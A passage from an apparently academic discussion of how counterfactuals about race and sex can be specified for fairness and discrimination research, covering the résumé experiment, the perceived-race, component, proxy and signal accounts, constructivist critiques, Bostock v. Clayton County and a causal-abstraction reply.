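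Holland's own reading is that the change must be possible in principle. Marcellesi replies that this is too vague to exclude race. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher takes embryos 30 days after conception, alters their genes at random and swaps them at random between mothers, so that both biology and upbringing vary. The experiment is impossible in practice and unethical, but it seems to break no law of logic or nature. Whether it would change a child's race depends on what race is. If a child's race depends partly on who her biological parents are, the experiment would not change it.

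Even a successful version might answer the wrong question. Weinberger points out that a woman who failed to get a job last week and suspects discrimination is not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. In that life she would probably never have applied for the job.

A third reading requires only that someone can describe the change precisely enough that two experimenters following the description would run the same experiment. The three readings differ on several ordinary cases.

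| Supposed change | Feasible now | Possible in principle | Precisely specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term of weekly lessons with a given tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making non-smokers smoke | No | Yes | Nearly |
| A body mass index of 25 instead of 32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another race from conception | No | Disputed | No |
| Another name on a job application | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a counterfactual specification, the last column matters most, because better data will not help if nobody has said what the change is.

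### Several versions of one treatment

Body mass index is in the table because people can change it, yet counterfactuals about it may still be ill defined. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that studies of obesity and mortality violate an assumption called consistency, which states that if A = a for some person, then her actual outcome Y equals her potential outcome Y(a). Consistency fails when "a" is a label for several different treatments, because then Y(a) may not be a single quantity.

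Suppose 1,000 people have a body mass index of 32, and 100 of them would die within ten years if nothing changed. There are three ways to lower all 1,000 people's index to 25.

| Method | Deaths within ten years | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 70 | −30 |
| Diet | 85 | −15 |
| Taking up smoking | 120 | +20 |

Everyone ends with the same index, but "the effect of an index of 25" could mean any of the three differences. A study that ignores how people lost weight will report some average of them. In a town where 50% of people lost weight by exercise, 30% by diet and 20% by smoking, there would be 84.5 deaths per 1,000. If 20% had exercised and 50% had smoked, there would be 99.5. The apparent benefit falls from 15.5 to 0.5 deaths prevented per 1,000, though body weight is the same in both towns. The problem is worse for an individual. If a woman would survive if she exercised but die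 if she smoked, the question of whether she would have lived with an index of 25 has no answer.

Pearl wants the effect of weight alone, but none of these figures need be that effect, and the three experiments do not reveal it. Lower weight might prevent 20 deaths while, through other effects, exercise prevents 10 more, dieting causes 5 and smoking causes 40. The totals would be the same if lower weight prevented only 10 deaths and, through other effects, exercise prevented 20 more, dieting prevented 5 more and smoking caused 30. If the effects simply add up, a researcher could choose between these accounts with further evidence, such as the number of deaths smoking causes when weight stays constant. So Pearl's quantity may be definite, but finding it takes a good deal of theory.

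Several versions of a change do no harm if they all lead to the same outcome. The lawyer and statistician Jim Greiner makes this point about smoking in a blog post, *Causation and Manipulation*. He asks whether anyone who accepts that smoking causes lung cancer has ever bothered to say how people would be made to smoke. What got them started hardly seems to matter.

With race, the choice of intervention does matter. Weinberger thinks the usual difficulty with race is that there are too many possible interventions, not that there are none. An experimenter might change someone's appearance, how other people see them in one setting, or whether their society has racial disparities at all. The student who scored 65 would have scored 68 and failed if the only change had been that the examiners believed she was in group 1. She would have scored 73 and passed if her choice of subjects had changed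 too. So "had she been in group 1" doesn't determine the college's decision until someone specifies which change is meant.

### The résumé experiment

Researchers who accept some form of the maxim usually look for a narrower change that someone can make. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a name that sounded either white or Black. They chose the names from birth records, then surveyed people to check whether they associated the names with the intended race. Weinberger notes that Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not identify those names as Black, although both are disproportionately common among African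 Americans.

Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The names were assigned at random, so it is reasonable to attribute the gap of 3.2 percentage points to them. The gap is an average, so it does not identify which unsuccessful résumés would have received a call under another name.

Almost nobody disputes the figures, but people disagree about what caused them. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, treat the cause as the decision-maker's perception of race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race up into elements, some of which can vary. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, intervene on proxies, variables that race influences and that stand in for it. Weinberger prefers to speak of signals.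 Each proposal gives a different antecedent for the counterfactual about someone who did not get a call.

| What changes | New antecedent | What the 3.2 points measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived race | Had the employer believed she was white | The effect of employers' beliefs about race |
| A component of race | Had her name, one element of race, been different | The effect of that element |
| A proxy | Had her name, which stands in for race, been different | The effect of a variable that should not matter |
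| A signal | Had her résumé carried the name she would have had if white | The effect of race, so far as the name transmits it |

### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin start the treatment at the moment an employer first perceives an applicant's race, which tells a researcher what to hold fixed. The applicant's degree comes before that moment, so a study can compare applicants with the same degree. The interviewer's impression of her confidence comes afterwards and may result from the perception, so holding it fixed could hide some of the discrimination.

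The approach works only if there is a decision-maker whose perception could have been different. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, thinks it works for a jury in a death penalty case or a firm facing a lawsuit, but not for "the public" or all employers in the United States, because there is no single moment when treatment begins. The résumé experiment covers many employers, but each reads a particular résumé at a particular time. Marcellesi objects that studies of wages or health care across a whole society have no such structure, so it is unclear whose perceptions they would measure.

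Perceived race also leaves out whatever happened before it was perceived. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner accepts that this suits some legal questions better than others. Courts do not usually hold an employer responsible for the poor schools an applicant attended. But suppose a university gives women's teams less money because its female students say they are less interested in sport. We may not want the university to take that lack of interest as given, since earlier stereotyping probably contributed to it. A bank similarly has to choose whether to take an applicant's low income as given.

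Weinberger adds that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal model. In a simple model of hiring, race affects the decision both directly and through qualifications. The employer's perception of the applicant's race may explain the direct effect, but it cannot explain why the applicant left school with fewer qualifications.

Marcellesi also objects that the move to perceptions is ad hoc. If employers respond to perceived race, why not say that they respond only to perceived education? One could say that, since a forged degree will get someone an interview as easily as a real one until the employer checks it.

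### Components of race and sex

Sen and Wasow compare race to a bundle of sticks. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but a researcher can change a single element, such as a name or a neighbourhood, or compare members of the same racial group who differ in it. Researchers can then measure each element's effect, but these measurements don't show how the elements relate to one another or to race as a whole, and the effects may not add up. If an employer turns down anyone with either a Black-sounding name or an address in a Black neighbourhood, changing only one makes no difference to an applicant who has both.

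Weinberger objects that calling the name a part of race does not explain how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names. They chose names to vary what an employer would infer about an applicant's race.

*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* develops the idea of components in more detail. On the 1987 SAT, an American college admissions test, about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a mathematics question about basketball. The question of how a girl would have done had she been a boy is ambiguous, so the paper instead considers how she would have done with the exposure to sport typical of boys. An experimenter could study this by giving some students a short lesson on the rules of basketball and others an irrelevant lesson.

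A second example is a New York algebra question that required students to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. The paper divides being an English learner into two components. One is vocabulary, which should not affect an algebra mark. The other is how well the student understands lessons in English, which affects how much algebra she learns. The question is unfair if, for some level of ability θ,

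P(correct, given high vocabulary) ≠ P(correct, given low vocabulary)

where both probabilities keep the student's understanding of lessons at the same level and apply to students whose algebra ability at that level is θ. The comparison makes sense only if the components are separable. Knowing the word "tricycle" must not improve a student's algebra, and understanding her lessons must affect her answer only through her algebra.

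A supposed change of this kind is much clearer than a change of sex. But the estimates depend on the strong assumption that the component and the group always go together in the existing data. In the basketball example, every boy had high exposure to male-dominated sports and every girl had low exposure. The formula for the effect of exposure is therefore the usual formula for the effect of gender, which compares boys with girls of the same ability. It gives the same number, and only the assumptions justify attributing that number to sport. If girls did worse partly because their teachers had discouraged them from attempting word problems, the formula would include that in the effect of basketball.

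The paper also applies its method to 2,200 American adults and finds that English vocabulary affected their answers to two word problems, one about taxi fares per quarter mile and the other about books sold by the dozen. The two groups here are people with high and low scores on a vocabulary test, so the component and the group coincide by construction. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it does not show whether an attribute such as gender would divide into components as neatly.

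### Proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues wrote their definition for the designers of prediction software. A designer lists the proxies that should not influence a prediction R. The software is free of proxy discrimination if, for each proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. The designer never has to imagine changing anyone's race.

Suppose a lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy, with P = 1 for a wealthy area and P = 0 for a poor one, and that an applicant's income in thousands follows the equation

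Income = 30 + 10P + 5A + U

where A is 1 for one racial group and 0 for the other. If the lender ranks applicants by income, moving someone to the wealthy area raises her by 10. If the lender ranks them by income − 10P instead, the two changes cancel and the rule passes the test. But the new ranking equals 30 + 5A + U, so it still favours one group by 5. Counterfactual fairness would forbid this, whereas the proxy test permits it unless the designer finds another proxy that accounts for those five points.

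The test therefore depends on the designer's list, and a proxy can have several versions too. For example, moving to a wealthy area last month probably raises someone's income less than growing up there. A name on a form causes fewer such difficulties, which is one reason experimenters like to use them.

### Signals

Weinberger's account keeps race in the model and changes only the information that reaches the decision-maker. Let C be the racial category, S a signal that reliably tracks it, and Y the outcome. If people in category c usually send signal s, and people in category c′ usually send s′, the experimenter leaves the applicant's race the same, changes the signal from s to s′, and observes Y. This gives S the value it would have had if C had been different, whereas an ordinary intervention would set S without regard to C. When the signal is the only route from C to Y, the resulting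 change in Y is the whole effect of C.

Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to find out how authenticity affects a painting's price, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity matters because of social conventions about art, but it is not the same as the label in the catalogue. Weinberger thinks race can likewise be a social construct without being identical to the signs people use to recognise it.

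The account also covers experiments in which nobody's apparent race changes. In 2006 Grogger and Ridgeway compared the drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If the racial disparity in stops is larger by day, that is evidence that officers are using apparent race to decide whom to stop.

The signal account differs from the perceived-race account when an employer rejects a white applicant because they mistakenly believe he is Black. For Greiner and Rubin, he is clearly a victim of racial discrimination, because the employer's belief affected the decision. Weinberger accepts that he may not count as one on the signal account, since the signal did not track his race. The invented applicants in the résumé experiment had no race, so on Weinberger's account the result concerns discrimination only because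 real applicants' names carry information about race.

Weinberger also disagrees with Holland about why race is hard to treat as a cause. Holland worries that a person of another race would not be the same person. Weinberger thinks the issue is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. If moving someone from one group to another changed every fact about her, nobody could distinguish the claim that her group caused an outcome from the claim that it was merely evidence for it. We could distinguish them if race could vary alone, whether or not she remained the same person.

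This is convincing about causes in general, but a counterfactual specification depends to some extent on identity, because the applicant wants to know what the bank would have done with *her*. Changing a signal avoids the problem, since she and her history stay the same. The remaining question is whether one signal can change without the others.

Sometimes it can't. After the 2016 American presidential debates, some academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. That might suggest that viewers had not discriminated against Clinton. But people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and perhaps he should have changed his posture and his jokes as well.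 Once the list has no clear end, Weinberger concedes, the question no longer has a clear causal interpretation. A résumé avoids this because the employer sees so little of the applicant. (Swapping names in prompts to a language model looks equally simple, though it raises problems of its own.)

### What people perceive when they perceive race

All four proposals assume that an experimenter can change the racial information without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that this is possible even when the experimenter changes only a name on a file. They ask what people perceive when they perceive race.

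They imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, in a society that believes in witches. Officially, a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck, but people recognise witches by their pointed hats and warts. Ursula shows her subjects a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips. Some see her with the hat and warts, others without, and Ursula records who screams. The hat and warts probably change what the subjects take the act to be, so that one group sees a witch casting a spell and the other sees a woman talking to herself with a branch in her hand. Ursula might miss this and think that both groups saw the same act and differed only in a belief about the woman's weight.

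Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race works in a similar way. They cite a finding by Kunda and Thagard that people are more likely to regard a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads about an arrestee's race and previous arrests. Suppose prosecutors expect Black arrestees in their city to have three earlier arrests and white arrestees to have one, because they know whom the police tend to stop. If a Black man and a white man each have two, the Black man has one fewer than expected and the white man has one more. As long as prosecutors' expectations differ, a researcher can give the two men the same record or make their records equally far above or below what prosecutors expect, but not both.

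Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as part of race. If a Black-sounding name makes an employer think of poverty, a study could hold beliefs about poverty fixed to isolate race, or let them vary because they are part of what the employer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers often settle this with an unstated view of which beliefs an employer may fairly act on, then present the result as purely statistical. In their view, a conclusion like the one people drew from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment also needs a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. They do not reject that conclusion or say that tests for discrimination are impossible.

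Weinberger had already answered an earlier version of the argument, which Kohler-Hausmann published in 2018. That version describes a society where everyone must step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. Kohler-Hausmann says that an observer who studied only the effect of capes would miss what makes someone a Royal. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a Non-Royal is still a good way to test whether people make way for Royals. Weinberger's reply also partly answers the 2024 paper. "Had the name been Emily" is a definite change, however much an employer infers from the name. The 3.2 points are a real effect of that change, but they may reflect employers' beliefs about class as well as race.

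Weinberger also argues that the law must be able to separate race from everything else about a person, because otherwise it could not distinguish racial discrimination from an employer's simple dislike of an applicant. That is a good reason to want the separation, but it does not show that the separation is possible.

Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, offers a way to keep the experiments while accepting that race is socially constructed. Rose understands discrimination as treating people according to their perceived social identity, and recommends measuring how much a cue changes that perception. If swapping the names changed the perceived race for only 80% of employers, the effect on those employers would be 3.2 ÷ 0.8 = 4 percentage points. This division is valid only if the name affects callbacks solely through perceived race, so a researcher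 still has to specify whether an employer's thoughts about poverty count as part of perceived race.

A designer can respond by stating what should change and what should stay fixed. Consider software that advises prosecutors and has to treat a Black man with two earlier arrests as it would have treated him had he been perceived as white. The software could compare him with a white man who also has two arrests, or with a white man who has none, if each man then has one fewer than expected for his race. Both instructions are definite, and they may lead to different charges. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether a prosecutor may hold against the man a record that partly reflects how often the police stop Black men.

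## The view that race and sex cannot be changed alone

A firm turns down a pregnant applicant because she will soon need four months' leave. Whether it would have hired her had she been a man, with everything else the same, depends on whether "everything else" includes the pregnancy, the leave or neither. The firm would have hired a man who needed no leave but rejected one who needed four months off for an operation. Keeping the pregnancy fixed hardly helps, because although some transgender men become pregnant, a manager's reaction to one of them would depend on much more than his sex.

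A résumé can raise the same difficulty. Suppose Jamal's résumé lists a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. If he had been white and the résumé still listed Howard, an employer would be reading about a white man who chose a Black university, which is unusual and might lead the employer to infer things about him that they would not infer about Jamal. If the résumé listed a mostly white university of similar standing instead, his education would have changed along with his race.

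Researchers who vary only a name, or how a person is perceived, hope to avoid this difficulty by making the change smaller. Constructivists, who hold that race and sex as social categories come from history and custom more than from biology, think the difficulty lies in the categories themselves. Many argue that schooling, work and other people's expectations are part of what it is to be Black, or to be a woman, in a particular society. If so, nobody could change a person's race or sex without also changing those things.

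### Constitutive relations

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, start from the difference between causing something and being part of it. When someone breaks a window by throwing a rock, the throw causes the breakage. The two are separate events, and the throw comes first. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, because the molecule consists of those atoms in a certain arrangement.

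The two relations are easy to confuse because both can answer a "why" question. If someone asks why John is a Catholic, one answer is that his parents brought him up as one, which gives a cause. Another is that he believes in the resurrection and goes to Mass, which explains what his being a Catholic consists in.

Suppose a researcher draws a causal diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and to Sunday Mass, and wants to know how being Catholic affects some outcome apart from those two. The diagram allows the researcher to replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue while "Catholic" keeps its meaning and all its other effects. But if every Catholic made that change, Catholicism would be a different religion, and we would have no reason to expect any of its effects to stay the same.

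Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think diagrams of sex discrimination make the same mistake. In the Berkeley admissions data, the university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. Pearl draws one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, and treats the second as the discrimination. This assumes that sex would be the same thing, with the same direct effect on admission, in a world where men and women applied to mathematics equally often. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so removing it changes sex itself, although the diagram shows a change only in the choice of department.

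### The modularity argument

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* sets out the resulting argument in premises, which run roughly as follows.

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat her worse and her race causes them to do so.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if the model is modular, so that race can change while the other mechanisms stay as they are.
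3. Race is a social construction, and some of the features that a model would show as its causes or effects are parts of it. Race therefore cannot change while they stay as they are.
4. So causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The argument applies to sex as well. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, gives an example that casts doubt on Premise 1, even though the premise seems like common sense. An employer despises qualities he considers effeminate, so he fires any man or woman who is sensitive and caring at work. Changing the sex of any one of these employees would not have saved their job, yet the firings seem to have a lot to do with sex. A defender of the premise can plausibly reply that the employer's ideas about femininity caused the firings, but then the cause is no longer the sex of the person who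 lost the job.

A counterfactual specification does not depend on premise 1. A bank may want to treat an applicant as it would have treated her had she been of another race, whether or not this is what "discrimination" means. But the bank needs a response to premises 2 and 3, because together they imply that its instruction has no clear content.

Premise 2 follows from how structural causal models work, since an intervention replaces one equation and keeps the rest. If the change also alters what the other equations describe, the calculation still produces a number, but we no longer know what the number refers to. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that some real systems are not modular, such as a carburettor whose four equations all depend on the same parts. Pearl answers that we can imagine disabling a single mechanism even if no tool could disable it alone.

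Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this does not work for social categories, because the category we change turns into something else. They doubt that we would still be talking about race once we had changed it and kept everything else fixed. Similarly, if we remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, we are left with a hydroxide ion, and the behaviour of water is a poor guide to what the ion will do. Holland raised a different doubt, about whether an experimenter could give a person another race.

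Premise 3 is the most controversial, since constructivists disagree about how much race includes and only "thick" views support the premise. On "thin" views, a person's race consists only in appearance and ancestry, although society decides which appearances and ancestries matter. The person's school and income are separate from race and can be effects of it in a model. On thick views, social facts are part of race too. The philosopher Paul Taylor includes a person's position in patterns of employment and housing, and Charles Mills lists seven criteria, including culture, experience and how people identify themselves.

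A thick view may seem to imply that people can change race by moving house. Its defenders answer that no single feature has to determine a person's race. They add that thin views have trouble accounting for people who pass as members of another race, and for people whose race changes when they move to a country that classifies them differently.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the thick view by comparing sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them acts irrationally and unkindly, but no legislature needs to protect the group. If society instead steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, we would have reason to forbid discrimination against them, and having attached earlobes would mean more than having a certain shape of ear. They argue that sex must likewise be more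 than a bodily trait, because otherwise sex discrimination would not be a special kind of wrong.

This shows that we need social facts to explain why sex discrimination matters, but not that those facts are part of what sex is. Lead is a public concern because it damages people's bodies, but that damage is an effect of lead, not part of what lead is. Similarly, someone who regards sex as a trait can say that the law protects it because the trait has had terrible social effects.

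The premise also applies better to the category than to a single person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that Clara can be a Catholic even though she rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. They also say it is easy to tell a decision-maker about a Catholic candidate who doesn't go to Mass and see what happens. A bank's specification is about one applicant, and imagining a change in her file does not change what race means in society. So the bank can often say quite definitely what its software would have done with a different file. But if the thick view is right, the bank cannot claim that the two files differ only in race, because the other entries mean different things for people of different races.

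### Discrimination as a thick concept

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that even a perfectly clear counterfactual would not detect discrimination. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes about New York as a white man. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without identification. As a Black man, he would have had to pay for the newspaper. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that counterfactual but denies that it makes the shopkeeper's behaviour discriminatory.

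The argument uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between thin and thick ethical concepts. Thin concepts, such as "bad" and "right", evaluate an action but barely describe it. Thick concepts, such as "brutality" and "cowardice", both describe and evaluate, so nobody can apply them without some grasp of the situation. Kohler-Hausmann considers discrimination a thick concept. An action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. To recognise such an action, we need an account of what the category consists in and a moral theory of how people should treat one another given that the category exists.

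Suppose a police officer dislikes freckles and arrests a freckled man he would otherwise have let go. The freckles made the difference, as make-up did in the sketch. The arrest is unjust, but it isn't connected to any wider system that puts freckled people at a disadvantage. For Kohler-Hausmann, calling an act "discrimination" adds the claim that it has such a connection.

In a lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, an expert witness described an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission. The expert calculated that the man's chance would have been more than 36% if Harvard had treated him as a white applicant and more than 95% if it had treated him as an African American applicant. People can accept these counterfactual estimates and still disagree about whether the policy was wrong.

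Kohler-Hausmann applies the same reasoning to experiments. Suppose two invented applicants, one Black and one white, both have a high-school diploma. Because American cities long neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, an employer may take the two diplomas as evidence of different educations. A researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but that credential has its own associations, so no choice is neutral. Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but argues that they convince people because most of us already believe employers should treat applicants with those credentials alike.

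These arguments are persuasive that no treatment effect is enough to establish discrimination, but less convincing as a reason to do without treatment effects. Like "discrimination", the word "murder" both describes and condemns, yet a court trying someone for murder still has to find out whether the shot killed the victim. Similarly, a court that knows what employers owe to Black applicants may still need to know whether this employer would have called a white applicant.

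For a designer, the thick-concept argument mainly concerns whether a specification is the right one. Even if a system reproduced exactly the decision a bank would have made about a white applicant, whether its decision was fair would still be a moral question. The modularity argument concerns the prior question of whether any such decision exists.

### Whether counterfactual fairness needs a biological view of race

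In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) use the constructivist argument against counterfactual fairness, the definition of fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed. They conclude that counterfactual fairness "can require an incoherent theory" of what social categories are. In their example, an algorithm rejects a mortgage application from Nora, a Latina with an income of $40,000. The claim "If Nora's income had been $60,000, she would have received the loan" is fairly easy to understand, but "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan" requires a view about what being Latina is.

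Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of what race is. Racial sceptics think races do not exist, so they cannot suppose that Nora belongs to another one. Constructivists think race is a social category and keep the concept to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that race in this sense can vary separately from that purpose. The third view, that race is an inherited biological trait, suits a causal model well, but they reject it as scientifically outdated. They conclude that it is "perhaps" the only view left for someone who uses counterfactual fairness.

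The argument rules out constructivism too quickly. Money is a social construction that we keep for certain purposes, yet we can easily suppose that a £10 note had been a £20 note. Constructivists need a further reason to think race is different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race consists partly in the features a model holds fixed, but this reason applies only to thick views.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe the definition as assuming that everything about a person except her race stays the same, but Kusner and colleagues let a change in race alter whatever depends on it. Kasirzadeh and Smart later put the criticism in a stronger form when they ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on race. On a thick view, some features are neither independent of race nor effects of it, and the definition does not account for them.

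Kusner and colleagues suggested that a designer might intervene on something narrower, such as the race an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on what they perceive as race either. That is true, but a designer does not need everyone to agree. She can state what she means by "perceived race", and others can object to her choice.

Comparing possible worlds is also difficult. Lewis says to avoid large violations of natural law, but his priorities give little help in deciding whether a world where Nora is white and grew up in the same neighbourhood is closer than one where she is white and grew up somewhere richer. Pearl suggests that people agree on such comparisons because they live in the same world and share a mental model of its causes. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and may form different models of it. They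 therefore want designers to answer a list of questions before using counterfactuals about race or gender. Designers would at least learn which counterfactual they are using by answering these questions, which include which theory of race they are adopting and why, whom they consulted about it, and whether the answer about Nora would stay the same if they used possible worlds instead of causal models.

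### Changing one thing at a time

American courts have had to choose between counterfactuals of this kind. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that this protects employees fired for being gay or transgender. According to *Not the Standard You're Looking For* (Krishnamurthi, 2022), Justice Neil Gorsuch claimed to base his majority opinion on the text of the statute and the "simple" test of but-for causation. Gorsuch described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

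Suppose an employer fires a man for being gay. Gorsuch changes the man's sex but keeps his attraction to men, which gives a straight woman. The employer would not have fired her, so sex was a but-for cause of the firing. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the employer objected to same-sex attraction. If we change the man's sex but keep the same-sex attraction, we get a gay woman, whom the employer would also have fired.

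| | Stays the same | Changes along with sex | Person imagined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Attraction to men | Sexual orientation | A straight woman | Keeps the job |
| Alito's dissent | Same-sex attraction | Which sex attracts the employee | A gay woman | Loses the job |

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, point out that "attracted to men" and "attracted to his own sex" describe the same fact about the man at two levels of abstraction. Neither description is more accurate, but the test gives opposite results depending on which one we hold fixed, and neither the statute nor the nature of causation determines which we should choose.

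Let S be the employee's sex, P the sex of the people who attract him, and O his orientation, which is same-sex if S and P match and different-sex if they do not. Any two of these determine the third, so changing S also changes P or O. A modeller could treat S and P as basic and calculate O from them, which gives the majority's answer, or treat S and O as basic and calculate P, which gives Alito's. Both models are modular, and each gives exactly one answer about what would have happened had the employee been a woman. The difficulty has the same form as the one about Bizet and Verdi. It doesn't depend on any theory of social construction, since it arises even if sex is purely biological.

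Alito thought the employer's real objection settled the matter. An employer who fires anyone married to a person of another race could likewise say that he objects only to mixed marriages and treats Black and white employees alike. Most people would still call this racial discrimination, keeping the spouse's race fixed and changing the employee's. If they don't also keep the partner's sex fixed in the case of the gay employee, their reason must come from outside the logic of the test.

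Before the ruling, Dembroff and colleagues noticed a similar inconsistency among conservatives. They said that in cases about sex, conservatives prefer to change other things along with a person's sex, because with a narrower change separate bathrooms would count as discrimination. In cases about race, conservatives prefer to change only race, because affirmative action then counts as discrimination. In both areas, conservatives seem to make the moral judgement first and then choose a counterfactual that fits it.

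Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann draw a comparison with accident law, which uses but-for tests without this trouble. Suppose a driver travelling at 65 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone hits a child. If he had been driving at 70 instead, the child would probably still have been injured. A court asks what would have happened at 25 because the driver had a duty to keep to that speed. It first establishes what he should have done, then uses a counterfactual to find out whether his failure to do it caused the injury. In their view, courts should likewise decide what makes an employer's action discriminatory before they ask what it caused.

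A designer who tells software to treat a gay man "as if he had been a woman" faces the same choice as the Court. She can remove the ambiguity by writing "as if he had been a woman attracted to men", but she still needs a reason for choosing that comparison.

### A reply that uses two models

Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard agree with much of this but reject the modularity argument's conclusion. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, they say the argument relies on a hidden assumption that race and everything it consists in must appear in the same model. They instead put race in one model and its constituents in another.

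Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a crimson object. It seems true both that the bird pecked because the object was crimson and that it pecked because the object was red. But if we put shade and colour into one model as separate variables, the model is not modular, because nobody can turn a red object blue while it stays crimson. So we put shade and colour in two separate models.

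- The low-level model says how pecking depends on the exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise.
- The high-level model says how pecking depends on whether the object is red or blue.
- An alignment connects the two by giving a high-level value for each low-level one. Here crimson and scarlet both count as red, and cyan and turquoise both count as blue.

An alignment could connect any two models, so it has to pass a test called causal consistency. We can change something in the low-level model and translate the result into high-level terms, or we can translate the change first and make it in the high-level model. The two results must agree. If we repaint the crimson object cyan, the bird stops pecking. In high-level terms, we have changed red to blue, and the high-level model also predicts that the bird will stop. The same holds for every other pair of shades, so the alignment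 is causally consistent and we may say that redness causes the pecking.

The test fails for a bird that pecks at crimson but not at scarlet. The claim "had the object been red, the bird would have pecked" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the shade. Hernán and Taubman found the same problem with body mass index.

Race takes the place of colour in the full argument. The low-level model contains features such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and neighbourhood, and a constructivist theory supplies the alignment that maps combinations of these features to races. Changing someone's race means changing enough of the features that the alignment gives a different result. Race cannot change while all the features stay the same, but this is no more troubling than a red object being unable to turn blue and stay crimson. Each model is modular on its own, so premises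 2 and 3 can both be true without the conclusion following.

The same method explains what an experiment with résumés can show.

1. A second alignment connects a person's full set of features with her résumé and drops whatever the résumé leaves out. The employer sees only the résumé, so nothing that could affect the employer's decision is lost.
2. Many possible people could have sent a given résumé. Most of those who could have sent Greg's are white, and most of those who could have sent Jamal's are Black.
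3. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

where Résumé₁ and Résumé₂ are Greg's and Jamal's, and Race₁ and Race₂ are the races most common among the people who could have sent them.

An experimenter measures the right-hand side of the equation. If the equation holds, the gap of 3.2 percentage points in callbacks is an effect of race itself, even on the view that names are part of race. Accounts that replace race with perceptions or signals cannot support this conclusion. Mossé et al. object that perceptions of race are as entangled with perceptions of schooling as race is with schooling. They also object that the signal account works only if names and schools are not part of race, which amounts to a thin view of race.

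Some critics say that discrimination calls for a constitutive explanation rather than a causal one. Dembroff and colleagues give the example of Oona, whose father won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". They think the explanation lies in social norms about children rather than in her age as such. The reply is that we can ask two causal questions here. One is whether he would have let her watch if she had been an adult, which changes Oona's position under the existing alignment. The other is whether he would have let her watch if the norms of childhood had been different, which changes the alignment itself. Both questions also make sense for race.

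### Which features count as race

The reply removes the formal obstacle, but someone still has to supply the alignment. Consider the student who scored 65, whose group loses five points through students' choice of subjects and three through harsh examiners. If belonging to a group consists partly in being steered towards certain subjects, changing her group raises her score to 70. If it consists partly in how examiners regard her, the change raises her score to 68. If it includes both, her score rises to 73.

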